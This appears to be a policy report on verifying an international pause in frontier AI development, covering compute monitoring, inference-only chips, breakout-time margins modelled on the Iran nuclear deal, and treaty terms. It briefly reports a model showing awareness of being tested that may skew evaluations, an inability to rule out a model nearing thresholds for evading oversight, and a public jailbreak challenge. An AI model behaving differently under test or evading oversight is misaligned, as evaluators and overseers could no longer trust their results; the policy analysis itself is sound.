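Engineers had begun testing parts of this by late 2026. Amodo is building a pilot system that combines network taps with rerun samples on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing is setting up two servers, with 16 H100s in total, inside a government-funded research institute. Its equipment should show where the chips are, what kind of job they are running and which model is loaded. The institute will choose how to attack the equipment without telling Lucid beforehand, and the two have agreed to publish the results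 even if the equipment fails. This is a much better test than a demonstration by the company that built the equipment, but the project is due to take 18 months.

According to a review by Amodo, which Lucid also summarises, the mathematical methods for rerunning work have improved a lot, but most of the other things a working system needs have not. The review rated the security of the rerunning machines, the physical protection of equipment and the checks on installed taps as "not on track". It also found that nobody had begun serious attempts to defeat a complete system for rerunning work.

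| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What verifiers must trust | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload classification | Power and traffic measurements | An estimate of whether the chips are training | The sensors, and that nobody is disguising the work | Works on undisguised workloads |
| Limits on links | Slower cables, or devices that cap traffic | Slower training, with no report | The cables and devices | Could be installed with about a year's notice |
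| Rerunning samples | Recorded work and the declared model | A match or mismatch | The taps and the rerunning machine | Pilot on one rack |
| Security features in chips | The chip's own record | A signed statement | The chip's designer and manufacturer | Basic versions are common, but none is proven against a hostile state |
| Analog sensors | Power use and a list of jobs | The amount of computing the jobs don't explain | The sensors and their protective casing | Under test on two servers |

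Nobody has solved the problem of scale. A data center with 100,000 chips, eight to a server, has 12,500 servers, and someone would have to install verification devices on them and confirm that no cable bypasses the devices. Lucid says its equipment is "not a treaty-grade verification stack".

The field is at least growing. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) records that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss rerunning workloads, sensors and confidential computing. IFP has recommended that countries with national AI institutes jointly develop the technical capacity for verification. Governments that want to enforce a halt before these systems are ready need a simpler method.

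### Chips that cannot train

The simplest option is to stop making chips that can train frontier models. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, an essay from earlier in 2026, argued for a halt to AI hardware on the grounds that chips are the only physical choke point in AI's supply chain. It added that a halt would slow openly published models, which by one measure have trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. A rule that binds only the leading companies would do little to slow those models.

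In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from universities and institutes in the United States, Britain and Canada proposed a less sweeping version, which they call a hardwired pause. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, both of the University of California, Berkeley, explained it in an interview with Nautilus. Factories would switch from training-capable chips to inference-only chips, which would run existing models efficiently but restrict the operations needed to train new ones. Once there were enough inference-only chips, governments would phase out the old ones. The pause would last perhaps ten years.

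Chips designed for inference are not new. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports that the AI chip Google announced in 2016 was for inference and that its first training system followed a year later. The paper also describes a newer Google chip, Trillium, as focused on inference. But Google has said it trained its Gemini 2.0 models on Trillium, so a chip made mainly for inference may still be good at training. A treaty would have to set a technical limit on training performance and test chips against it.

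The surest way to prevent training is to build one model into the chip. The start-up Taalas has done this with its HC1, which has a small Llama model from Meta permanently etched into the silicon. According to AI Central's *Hardwired*, Taalas reports about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, 74 times the speed of an Nvidia H200, on a card that draws about 200 watts. The etched model has 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Llama 3.1-405B has about 50 times as many, so it would have to be spread over many chips. The HC1 is not completely fixed, since it has some memory for small add-ons that adjust the model's behaviour.

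Few companies want such chips today because a better model soon makes them obsolete. Fithian, Holliday and a Berkeley economist note in their Mint article, *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, that a halt on new models would remove this drawback.

### What the hardwired pause assumes

The plan assumes that the United States and China each want a pause if they can be confident the other is pausing too. Holliday thinks the United States could stop alone for a while and perhaps interest China in joining, but the full ten years would need both. Fithian said others could slow a superpower that openly refused, though this would be much harder than reaching an agreement with it. He considers secret production unlikely because so few companies can make the necessary machines and parts. ASML, for example, depends on mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. China has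 come closest to building its own complete supply chain but still needs foreign components.

Governments would also have to find and register the vast majority of existing chips, and missing even 1 percent would leave enough for a large training run. Fithian expects tax records to help, since a business that fails to report $10 million of equipment loses a large deduction. A government running a secret project would lack that incentive. Until the replacement chips arrived, inspectors would have to check that the registered chips were not training anything. A hardwired pause would therefore depend in its early years on the same unfinished methods it is meant to make less necessary.

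The best argument for the plan is that the most serious violations would have to be large, and small ones would matter much less. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra for four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. According to Mint, a violator would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to go well beyond today's best models, while pretending to use them for something else.

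But the number of chips required falls as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling by a factor of three each year, a developer could match Astra with about 11,000 chips after two years and two chips after ten. If the lack of large test runs slowed this to a factor of 1.5 a year, a developer would still need about 1,700 chips after ten years, few enough to fit in a building that satellites could easily miss. The plan's supporters acknowledge that the pause's possible length depends on this rate.

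### Costs and weak points

Replacing the world's 20 million or so frontier AI chips would cost around $600 billion at $31,000 each, the approximate price of an H100 in 2025. The extra cost might be much lower, because owners replace old chips anyway and inference-only chips could be cheaper. But the industry would have to redesign some of its newest systems. AI Central's *Tools For The Job* describes how Nvidia, AMD and others now pair specialised chips, which generate the answer, with general-purpose processors, which handle the question. Those processors are often the kind developers use for training.

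A hardwired pause would also stop useful training, such as training new models for medicine. The researchers suggest "scientific preserves" under international control, where scientists could use training-capable chips for work they had declared. This would concentrate the remaining chips at a few sites, which inspectors would have to watch very closely. The companies whose models won approval could become monopolies unless governments regulated them.

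Reinforcement learning is the most serious technical problem. A model could attempt millions of tasks on inference-only chips, and a violator would need training-capable chips only for learning from the results. Suppose the attempts account for 80 percent of the computing. A run that once needed 100,000 training-capable chips would then need only 20,000, plus inference-only chips that the agreement allows. The plan would therefore be much weaker if inference-only chips could run any model. Limiting them to approved models would close most of this gap, because reinforcement learning keeps changing the model and the chips could not run the changed versions. This limit matters more to the plan than making the chips slow at training.

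AI agents could also keep doing research on inference-only chips, adding to the untested ideas that developers could try once the pause ended. Compute can accumulate in the same way during other kinds of pause, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes how this can let a developer catch up afterwards. The hardwired pause reduces this danger more than a cap on training does, since the world would end the pause with fewer training-capable chips than it had at the start. But factories that had kept making advanced chips could presumably switch back to making training-capable ones.

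The plan also assumes that existing models are safe enough to use. If one turned out to be dangerous, governments would have to control inference too. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes two ways to do this. Governments could look for prohibited uses, such as developing biological weapons, or allow chips to run only models known not to be dangerous. Either way, they would have to monitor even small clusters that could run a dangerous model.

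Inference-only chips suit the second choice, but someone has to decide which models to approve, and testers cannot tell whether some models, like Astra, are safe. If governments approved such a model and later found a serious flaw, they could withdraw it from chips that load models as software. They would have to replace chips like the HC1, which have the model etched into the silicon.

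## How far below the danger point to set the limit

Inspectors would usually discover a violation late, because counting chips and checking logs takes months, and a well-hidden project might escape notice for years. A lower limit can compensate for this delay, because a violator that starts further from the danger point needs longer to reach it.

Three quantities matter here. Breakout time, $B$, is how long a violator needs to get from the permitted level to a dangerous capability. $D$ is the detection time, and $R$ is the time others then need to decide on a response and carry it out. The limit is low enough if

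$$B > D + R.$$

Under this rule, inspectors only have to see enough to stop a cheater from finishing. Better inspections shorten $D$, and governments can shorten $R$ by agreeing on penalties in advance. The limit has to make $B$ long enough to cover the remaining delay.

### The one-year target in the Iran deal

Iran and six world powers agreed to limit Iran's nuclear programme in July 2015. Iran's breakout time was how long it would need to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. American negotiators had instructions to raise it to one year and keep it there for at least a decade, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent of the isotope uranium-235, and centrifuges gradually raise that share to about 90 percent for a weapon.

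The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) reports that in 2013 Iran was running more than 10,000 centrifuges and had about 200 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 percent. Its breakout time, the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, was two to three months. Enriching uranium to 20 percent takes about nine-tenths of the effort needed to reach 90 percent.

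Negotiators therefore limited several things at once. For 15 years, Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. For ten years, it could enrich with only 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest type. The US government calculated that this combination gave a breakout time of 12 months. Negotiators could have loosened one limit if they had tightened another, such as by allowing a larger stockpile but fewer centrifuges. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?*, with the stockpile fixed at 300 kilograms, Iran would have needed about 13 times as many centrifuges to break out within four weeks.

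Experts disagreed about how long the margin would be, even though the physics was well understood. Before the Iran nuclear deal, the Washington Institute, a think tank, estimated that roughly similar limits would leave a margin of seven to nine months. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016) expected the margin to shrink to four months by the deal's 13th year, as Iran installed better centrifuges.

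The 12-month figure was also based on Iran using its declared sites. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* notes that American intelligence agencies thought Iran was more likely to build a bomb at secret ones. Working only in secret would have taken Iran much longer, but inspectors would also have taken longer to notice. The rule has to hold for both routes, and for AI as well. A government that openly leaves an agreement can use all its declared data centers at once, so $D$ is close to zero but $B$ is short. A secret project has fewer chips but more time before it is detected.

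The one-year margin was still in place when the United States withdrew from the deal in May 2018. Iran began exceeding the limits a year later and told inspectors in advance. By December 2020 its breakout time had fallen to three or four months, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2021). Iran started enriching to 60 percent in 2021, and by 2024 American officials put its breakout time at one or two weeks. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. That August, Britain, France and Germany began the procedure that restored UN sanctions a month later, and in October Iran declared the deal's restrictions over.

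Detection took almost no time in this case, but the Europeans waited six years to restore sanctions, partly because they hoped to revive the deal. A margin gives governments time to respond but does not ensure that they will agree on what to do. Anyone who assumes that $R$ will be a few months should say which government would act and how.

### The IAEA's detection goals

In the Iran deal, negotiators restricted nuclear material tightly enough that they would have time to respond. The IAEA usually has to take a country's material as given and decide how often to inspect it. The agency starts with the conversion time, which is how long a country would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb if everything else were ready. The conversion times below come from the 2022 edition of the IAEA glossary, and the goals come from an older edition quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards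 for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran 2005).

| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in compounds such as oxides | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

Cochran was puzzled that the goal for metal was about three times as long as the conversion time. He also argued that both periods were far too short for diplomacy, because a country could finish its bomb parts before the IAEA's staff had reported to its board and the board had gone to the UN Security Council. Inspections were less frequent than the goals required because money was short and member countries resisted.

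An AI agreement could easily repeat this mistake. A promise to discover any secret training run within three months would sound strict, but it would achieve little if the run took only two months.

### A proposal to apply the rule to AI

A proposal from September 2026, timed to come out before a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, borrows the Iran deal's method. It would set the limit so that a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to get from that limit to a dangerous capability. It rejects freezing AI at today's level or just below a capability considered dangerous. Dangerous here means full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors without human help, or the ability to help someone carry out a biological attack.

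The proposed margin is based on how slowly institutions react. Many organisations hold their top-level meetings only once a year, so the true breakout time should be at least a year. Estimates for AI could be badly wrong, so the target is up to three years. If an estimate of three years turned out to be one, governments could still act. The same error would reduce a one-year estimate to four months.

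The author also guessed that AI companies were only one to two years from full self-improvement. If so, the limit would have to be below the best existing models, unless governments also restricted chips severely. The author's instinct was to delete the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and it cannot run without them. Deleting them goes further than a halt, which leaves existing systems in use, because customers would lose products they rely on.

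Limiting chips could replace some of this deletion. In one hypothetical example, a pause that permits GPT-6 might give the same breakout time as one that permits only the weaker Fable 5.0 but twice as many chips per developer. Limits on uranium stockpiles and centrifuges can be traded off in a similar way.

The limit could also move down during the pause. If somebody leaked a method that made AI 20 percent more efficient, the overseeing body could order developers to delete the strongest permitted model and return to the previous one. If somebody released a model above the limit, the body could reduce the number of chips each developer may hold.

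All the main numbers are the author's judgments, including the one-year minimum, the distance to self-improvement and the two-for-one trade in chips. The proposal gives no estimate of detection time, so nobody can tell whether two to three years is enough.

### Working out the margin

Suppose inspectors and intelligence services together have a 20 percent chance each quarter of detecting a secret project. This is about the same as the 60 percent chance per year used in an earlier example. After $n$ quarters, the chance that they have detected it is

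$$1 - 0.8^{n},$$

which is 89 percent after ten quarters and 91 percent after 11. Governments that want to be at least 90 percent sure must therefore allow 33 months for detection. If they need another six months to decide and respond, the breakout time must exceed 39 months.

Doubling the chance of detection to 40 percent per quarter cuts the wait to five quarters and the required breakout time to 21 months. Halving the six-month response time used throughout the table would shorten the required breakout time by only three months.

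| Chance of detection per quarter | Quarters to pass 90 percent | Breakout time must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 22 | 72 months |
| 20 percent | 11 | 39 months |
| 40 percent | 5 | 21 months |
| 70 percent | 2 | 12 months |

By this measure, a three-year breakout time would be nearly long enough if inspectors had a 20 percent chance of detecting a secret AI project each quarter. But if the true breakout time were one year, they would need a 70 percent chance each quarter, and nobody has shown that outsiders can detect secret projects that reliably.

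Drafters who base the margin on the average detection time could easily make it too small. At a detection rate of 20 percent per quarter, the average is five quarters, which suggests a breakout time of 21 months, but a third of violators would still be undetected after five quarters. If more than 10 percent of projects are of a kind that inspectors never find, no margin can give 90 percent confidence.

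The same calculation can set a target for counting chips. Suppose a dangerous model takes $10^{26}$ FLOP to train. The 202,000 chips left out by a 1 percent counting error could train it in about two weeks. For training to take at least 39 months, a violator could have at most about 2,400 hidden H100s working at 40 percent of full speed. For 21 months, the limit is about 4,500. If danger began at $10^{27}$ FLOP, both limits would be ten times higher. Better detection therefore nearly doubles the number of chips that inspectors can safely miss, but even the higher limits are far below the errors in current counts.

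Lowering the cap on permitted models hardly changes how much computing a violator would have left to do. A violator that could build on a permitted model of $10^{25}$ FLOP would still have 90 percent of the computing left. With a cap of $10^{24}$, it would have 99 percent left. Uranium is different because enriching it to 20 percent takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. A lower cap on AI helps mainly by keeping developers from gaining experience with large runs and by making the permitted models less useful for doing research.

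### Why the last stretch may go fastest

A permitted AI model can speed up development by helping to design its successor, whereas enriched uranium does not make centrifuges spin faster. Suppose a developer at the limit would need 36 months to reach the danger point at today's pace. If AI assistance doubled the pace from the start, it would take 18 months. If the pace instead doubled after each third of the distance, the three parts would take 12, six and three months, for a total of 21. In that case, a violator caught after 18 months would be only three months from the danger point.

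The effect depends on how much AI speeds up research, and the evidence is mixed. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. If so, any margin calculated from the earlier pace would last half as long. thezvi quotes METR as seeing no significant bottleneck to further progress in the next 12 months, though METR was not confident about this.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, by contrast finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that Google surveyed 12 senior managers and specialists, and that AI wrote more than 75 percent of the lab's production code but about 88 percent of changes still needed human work. People still chose the research directions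 and worked out why training runs had gone wrong.

Google also measured its progress with an index built from 92 tests. The index rose by 0.118 points a month after April 1, 2026, compared with 0.091 before, an increase of 30 percent in the pace. The difference was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance, but a few months of data could easily fail to confirm a real change. If the pace did increase by 30 percent, a three-year margin would shrink to about 28 months. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more investment and computing power.

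Google's leaders have described the same work differently. Co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was getting onto the path of recursive self-improvement, according to the iXBT article. Big Technology's *Far from RSI?* reported that chief executive Sundar Pichai said that month that the industry was "pretty far from the end state" of recursive self-improvement, though he acknowledged that AI agents already helped researchers build models.

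On November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that he also said Google would keep humans overseeing the process because of concerns about losing control. But he gave no details of how Google uses the method, and he credited much of the improvement to investments made six or seven months earlier, according to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*.

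Kavukcuoglu's remarks do not refute the October report, because they came later, after Google had released more models, and because AI can be a major help without measurably raising the overall pace. The report is better evidence for the period it covers because it contains measurements. But Google's finding that its models did not measurably raise the pace does not rule out that Anthropic's models did, and a violator would use the most helpful model it could get.

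Experts already disagreed before these figures appeared. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, describes a July 2025 workshop where views ranged from expecting rapid acceleration to seeing AI as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Until the evidence improves, drafters should calculate the margin at both the present pace and twice that pace. To meet the 39-month requirement in both cases, a limit would need a breakout time of 78 months at the present pace.

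### Nobody can measure the distance

Engineers can measure how much work a uranium centrifuge does. The United States had a set of Iran's oldest centrifuge model for testing, according to a newspaper report cited by the Arms Control Association. Estimates of Iran's breakout time in June 2020 still ranged from three to six months, because less was known about its newer machines.

AI has no comparable unit of work. According to the iXBT article, specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind interviewed for an October 2026 report by Gladstone AI expected full self-improvement in three to 12 months. The September proposal estimated one to two years, and Pichai thought it was far off. To stretch 12 months to 39, a restriction would have to slow a violator to less than a third of the present pace, or to a thirteenth if the starting point is three months.

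A training threshold does not solve this problem. Scher and colleagues set theirs low because they had no measured danger point, and they expect models trained at that level to be more capable, perhaps much more capable, by the time their agreement takes effect.

Tests of finished models help less than they seem to, because they can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. A model may do poorly because testers did not find the right instructions, give it the right tools or train it further on the task. It may also perform differently because it recognises the test. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi writes that Argon was much more aware of being tested than earlier Gemini models, and that the evidence is mixed on how much this affected the results.

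Even a company testing its own model can be unsure of the answer. In the report quoted there, Google could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching thresholds for helping with major cyberattacks, providing dangerous biological information, and evading human oversight. If drafters treat "cannot rule out" as proof of danger, the permitted level may already be too high and the breakout time may be zero. If they wait for tests that clearly show danger, they may discover the danger point only after a model has passed it.

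The breakout rule is therefore a poor way to calculate an exact limit, but it can still rule out bad ones. If a limit gives a breakout time of 12 months even under optimistic assumptions, and governments need 39 months, the limit is too high, whatever the true distance to the danger point is.

### Openly released models

Deleting a company's strongest models would lengthen the breakout time only if violators could not get something nearly as good elsewhere. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and no government can recall all the copies. A rollback can therefore set a violator back no further than the best openly released model.

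Two of these models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, already used well above the training compute that Scher and colleagues' proposed cap would allow. Training gpt-oss-120B took about $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The cap could stop developers from training more models on that scale, but anyone who had saved a copy of these two would still have it.

The September proposal put the best open models six to eight months behind the closed ones, whereas another measure gives an average of about three months. Suppose the best closed models are 18 months from danger at the present pace, and the best open ones are six months behind them. Deleting every model stronger than the open ones would increase the distance to 24 months. For a violator to need 39 months, restrictions would then have to slow it to about 62 percent of the present pace, compared with 46 percent without the deletion. If the open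 models were only three months behind, the figure after deletion would be 54 percent. Deletion helps, but limits on chips and research would still have to provide most of the added time.

Deletion is also hard to verify. A government or company could claim to have erased a model but keep a secret copy, which would fit on a few storage drives. Such a violator would still be 18 months from danger, and only tighter limits on its chips or research could lengthen its breakout time.

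## How long to hold a restriction, and when to change it

A limit that at first gives others enough time to respond to a violation may not do so five years later, because better algorithms let a violator do more with the same chips. A longer restriction is also more burdensome and gives more governments a reason to leave. Most drafters have chosen a term by guessing how long safety research will take, with little regard for whether anyone can check compliance.

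### Terms from two weeks to several decades

Amodei's waiting period is the shortest. A developer would keep a much stronger model away from capability research for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and in the passage Lifland quotes, a government agency could extend this substantially. A new wait would begin with every such model. Amodei wants to slow the loop in which each model speeds up work on the next, so the wait has to be long compared with the time between models. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic has started with 14 days and may increase this over time.

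These waits would delay superintelligence by less than their combined length. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude will follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, and six of 60 days to 360. The actual delay would be shorter because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker, during each wait. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tried both waits in a simulation built by Lifland's group. Superintelligence arrived 37 days later with the 14-day wait and 126 days later with the 60-day wait.

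Lifland's own estimate is that 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. This assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The two estimates use the same group's modelling, so their rough agreement only weakly supports either.

In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express. In Gould and Bostock's results, a 60-day wait produces an average of 2.1 days of delay per day of waiting, down from 2.6 for a 14-day wait. Even if the ratio fell no further, a year's delay would require a wait of about 174 days, nearly twice the longest wait Amodei suggests.

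Finke recommends five years for an international compute cap, because nobody can yet say what would make the cap safe to lift. A new organisation would spend those years working out the conditions for lifting it. If the parties then rejected the conditions, they could agree to extend the cap for another two years.

The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues has no end date, and its members would review it every three years. The drafters expect that a halt may last decades. They think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, and that ending a long halt early is easier than prolonging a short one. The hardwired pause falls between these lengths, at perhaps ten years.

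The alignment researcher Paul Christiano would pause progress on frontier algorithms until security and alignment are ready for more, but he gives no date, according to thezvi (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

These numbers reflect a disagreement about how long it will take to make powerful AI safe. Amodei thinks a year or two would help greatly. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and will therefore require an international agreement. Better verification would make the longer restrictions less dangerous for the countries that comply with them, but it would not settle this disagreement.

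### Conditions for loosening a limit

A relaxation condition loosens a restriction once the parties have met it. Finke grades such conditions by four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** the condition holds only when the danger has really fallen, even if companies with money at stake try to satisfy its wording.
- **Verifiability:** every party can tell whether the condition holds.
- **Preservation of sovereignty:** a government keeps a way out if it changes its mind.
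- **Precedent:** earlier treaties have used something similar successfully.

Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Governments that feared it less would probably care more about sovereignty and about conditions they could easily check.

| Finke's condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
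|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the limit stays until all parties agree to end it | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
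| A specification that the parties agree on later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Anyone can check whether an end date has passed, but the date has no connection to the danger, and developers who expect the restriction to end would spend the last months preparing to resume. A record without incidents covers only the models already in use, and anyone who wanted the restriction to continue could cause an incident. Finke doubts that such a record would show much about stronger models, so the medium grade for accuracy seems too high.

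A global project would replace competing companies with one developer that could balance speed against safety. But if the restriction could end only after a particular country joined the project, that country could prolong the restriction by staying out.

Preparedness covers both safety research and society's defences, for example against cyberattacks and mass unemployment. It is the only condition that Finke grades high for accuracy, but also the hardest to write down. A council of experts could judge whether preparedness is sufficient, but governments might weigh the risks differently. A test could replace the council. Finke describes one in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from an AI system, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. Several people then did so within five days in a challenge open to anyone. A treaty that relied on the first result would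 have loosened its limit too early.

Finke therefore recommends setting limits from the first day and leaving the conditions for lifting them until later. Governments also acted in stages to protect the ozone layer, but in the reverse order. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its members mainly to research, and the Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. The conditions for lifting the AI limits would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse, and severe disruption to society.

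All of this concerns whether the world is ready for stronger AI. Safety researchers could finish their work while a secret project remained undiscovered, so when compliance is hard to observe, drafters also need a condition for whether the parties have kept to the present limit. One such condition is that inspectors have traced a set share of the world's chips.

Anthropic's restrictions on itself in late 2026 mix dates and conditions. The 14-day wait ends on a fixed day. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers, programs that screen for misuse, improve. It will also extend its six-week pretraining delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

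Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied and gives no dates that outsiders can check. The blog accepts that the company delayed something, because Anthropic's October share prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk.

### Leaving early

Finke would let a country withdraw with four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months.

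The shorter notice period is meant to let members respond to a country outside the agreement. Finke imagines one that acquires enough chips to train at the permitted limit and starts building a data center for them. The fastest planned gigawatt site will take 12 months to build, but one developer finished a frontier facility in about four. If members had to give a year's notice, the cap might still bind them eight months after the outside country started training. Four months' notice is shorter than most treaties require, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau examined. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country could build frontier AI.

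The longer notice period protects the members that stay. A superpower that withdraws already has its data centers, so it does not have to wait for construction. With 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of full speed, it could finish a training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP in 29 days. The other members would have about five months before such a run finished if the notice period were four months, and about 13 months if it were 12. If they need six months to decide and respond, as in the earlier example of breakout time, four months' notice is too short.

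Twelve months is the better choice, as long as members can respond to an outsider without leaving. They could vote to raise the cap for everyone or cut off the outsider's supply of chips. Either response would address the case Finke worries about and keep the inspections going.

The treaties in Finke's survey vary widely in their terms, as these examples show.

| Treaty | Term | Notice | What happened |
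|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | To the end of 1936, then until a member gave notice | 2 years | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended for everyone |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, then a conference | 3 months | Members made it permanent in 1995. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993 and 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | 6 months | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
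| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Unlimited | 1 year, after the first 4 | Nobody has left |
| New START, 2010 | 10 years, plus up to 5 | 3 months | The parties extended it once. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and it expired in 2026 |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Unlimited | 1 year, after the first 3 | The United States has left twice |

A country can prepare during a notice period. Japanese engineers designed the Yamato, the heaviest battleship ever built, before the naval limits ended, and a shipyard laid its keel ten months afterwards. A country can also cut the period short. North Korea suspended its first withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty one day before it was due to take effect, and in 2003 it claimed that it had only that one day of notice left to give. An AI agreement should state that if a country suspends its notice and later decides to withdraw, the full notice period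 starts again, and that inspections continue until the last day.

### When the term ends and verification is still missing

Suppose inspectors still cannot account for a million chips on the last day of a five-year restriction. The parties may be unable to agree on anything by then, so the agreement has to specify in advance what happens in that case.

If the restriction simply expires, the country with the most data centers and a training run ready to start benefits most. Countries that want to resume also have a reason to obstruct inspectors, because they lose nothing if verification is incomplete. Finke's proposal has the same weakness because its cap ends if the parties can agree on neither the conditions nor an extension. Even friendly negotiations can overrun. START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, expired in December 2009 before its successor was ready, and American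 and Russian inspectors did not visit each other's missile bases for more than a year. Neither country rushed to expand its arsenal during that time, but missile forces change much more slowly than AI.

Automatic extension removes the reward for obstruction, because a country that wants to resume development must first help finish the checks. But it also favours the country in the lead, which keeps its position while rivals stand still, and anyone already cheating, who gets more time. The Washington Naval Treaty had a version of this default and would have continued past 1936 if no country had given notice.

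Drafters could instead have the limit tighten until verification improves. That makes sense if the uncertainty itself is dangerous, but it punishes countries that allowed inspections as well as those that refused. Countries with little AI industry would lose least, and they might obstruct inspections to hold their rivals back. A tighter limit also makes a secret violation more valuable, as Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control predicts.

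A fresh vote on a restriction favours whoever can block it. A single country can end the restriction if extending it requires everyone's consent, or prolong it indefinitely if ending it requires everyone's consent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty handled this by limiting the choices. After 25 years, a majority of members would decide whether to make the treaty permanent or extend it for one or more fixed periods, with no option to let it expire.

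The best default depends on why verification is missing. If the verification technology is late, the restriction should stay at the same level for another year. If one country has kept inspectors out, only that country's limit should tighten, as in the example ladder. After two extensions the members should vote, and if the vote fails, the limit should rise in small steps instead of disappearing all at once. This still gives an obstructive country some of what it wants, but slowly enough for the others to see what it does.

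A company that pauses alone has more reason to let its pause expire. A short pause limits the company's losses, and the company cannot bind its rivals. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends pauses in which one company stops training, moves staff to alignment and products, and resumes if nobody follows. Irving adds that a promise to pause only if others do is harder to keep than it sounds, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals.

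### What a clean record is worth

Waiting can be informative if inspectors have a real chance of catching a violation. Let $p_0$ be the probability at the start that a party is cheating, and $q$ the chance per quarter of catching it if it is. After $n$ quarters without an alarm, the probability is

$$p_n = \frac{p_0(1-q)^n}{p_0(1-q)^n + 1 - p_0}.$$

If the probability of a hidden violation starts at 20 percent and a violation has a 20 percent chance of being detected each quarter, the probability falls to 9 percent after one year without a detection, 4 percent after two and 1.7 percent after three. The first year lowers it by about 11 percentage points and the third by just over two.

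Whether another quarter of waiting is worthwhile depends on what it might reveal. Let $H$ be the harm of loosening the limit while a party is cheating, compared with catching it first. Let $c$ be the cost of holding the limit for one more quarter, after subtracting the value of any safety research done in that time. One more quarter catches a cheat with probability $p_n q$, so it is worth its cost only if $p_n q H$ is greater than $c$. The limit should therefore loosen once

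$$p_n \le \frac{c}{qH}.$$

Because $p_n$ falls with every clean quarter, once waiting is no longer worthwhile, it stays that way unless something else changes. The table uses $c = 1$ and a starting probability of 20 percent.

| Chance of detection per quarter | Clean quarters needed if $H$ is 100 | Clean quarters needed if $H$ is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0 | 49 |
| 10 percent | 8 | 31 |
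| 20 percent | 7 | 18 |
| 40 percent | 5 | 10 |

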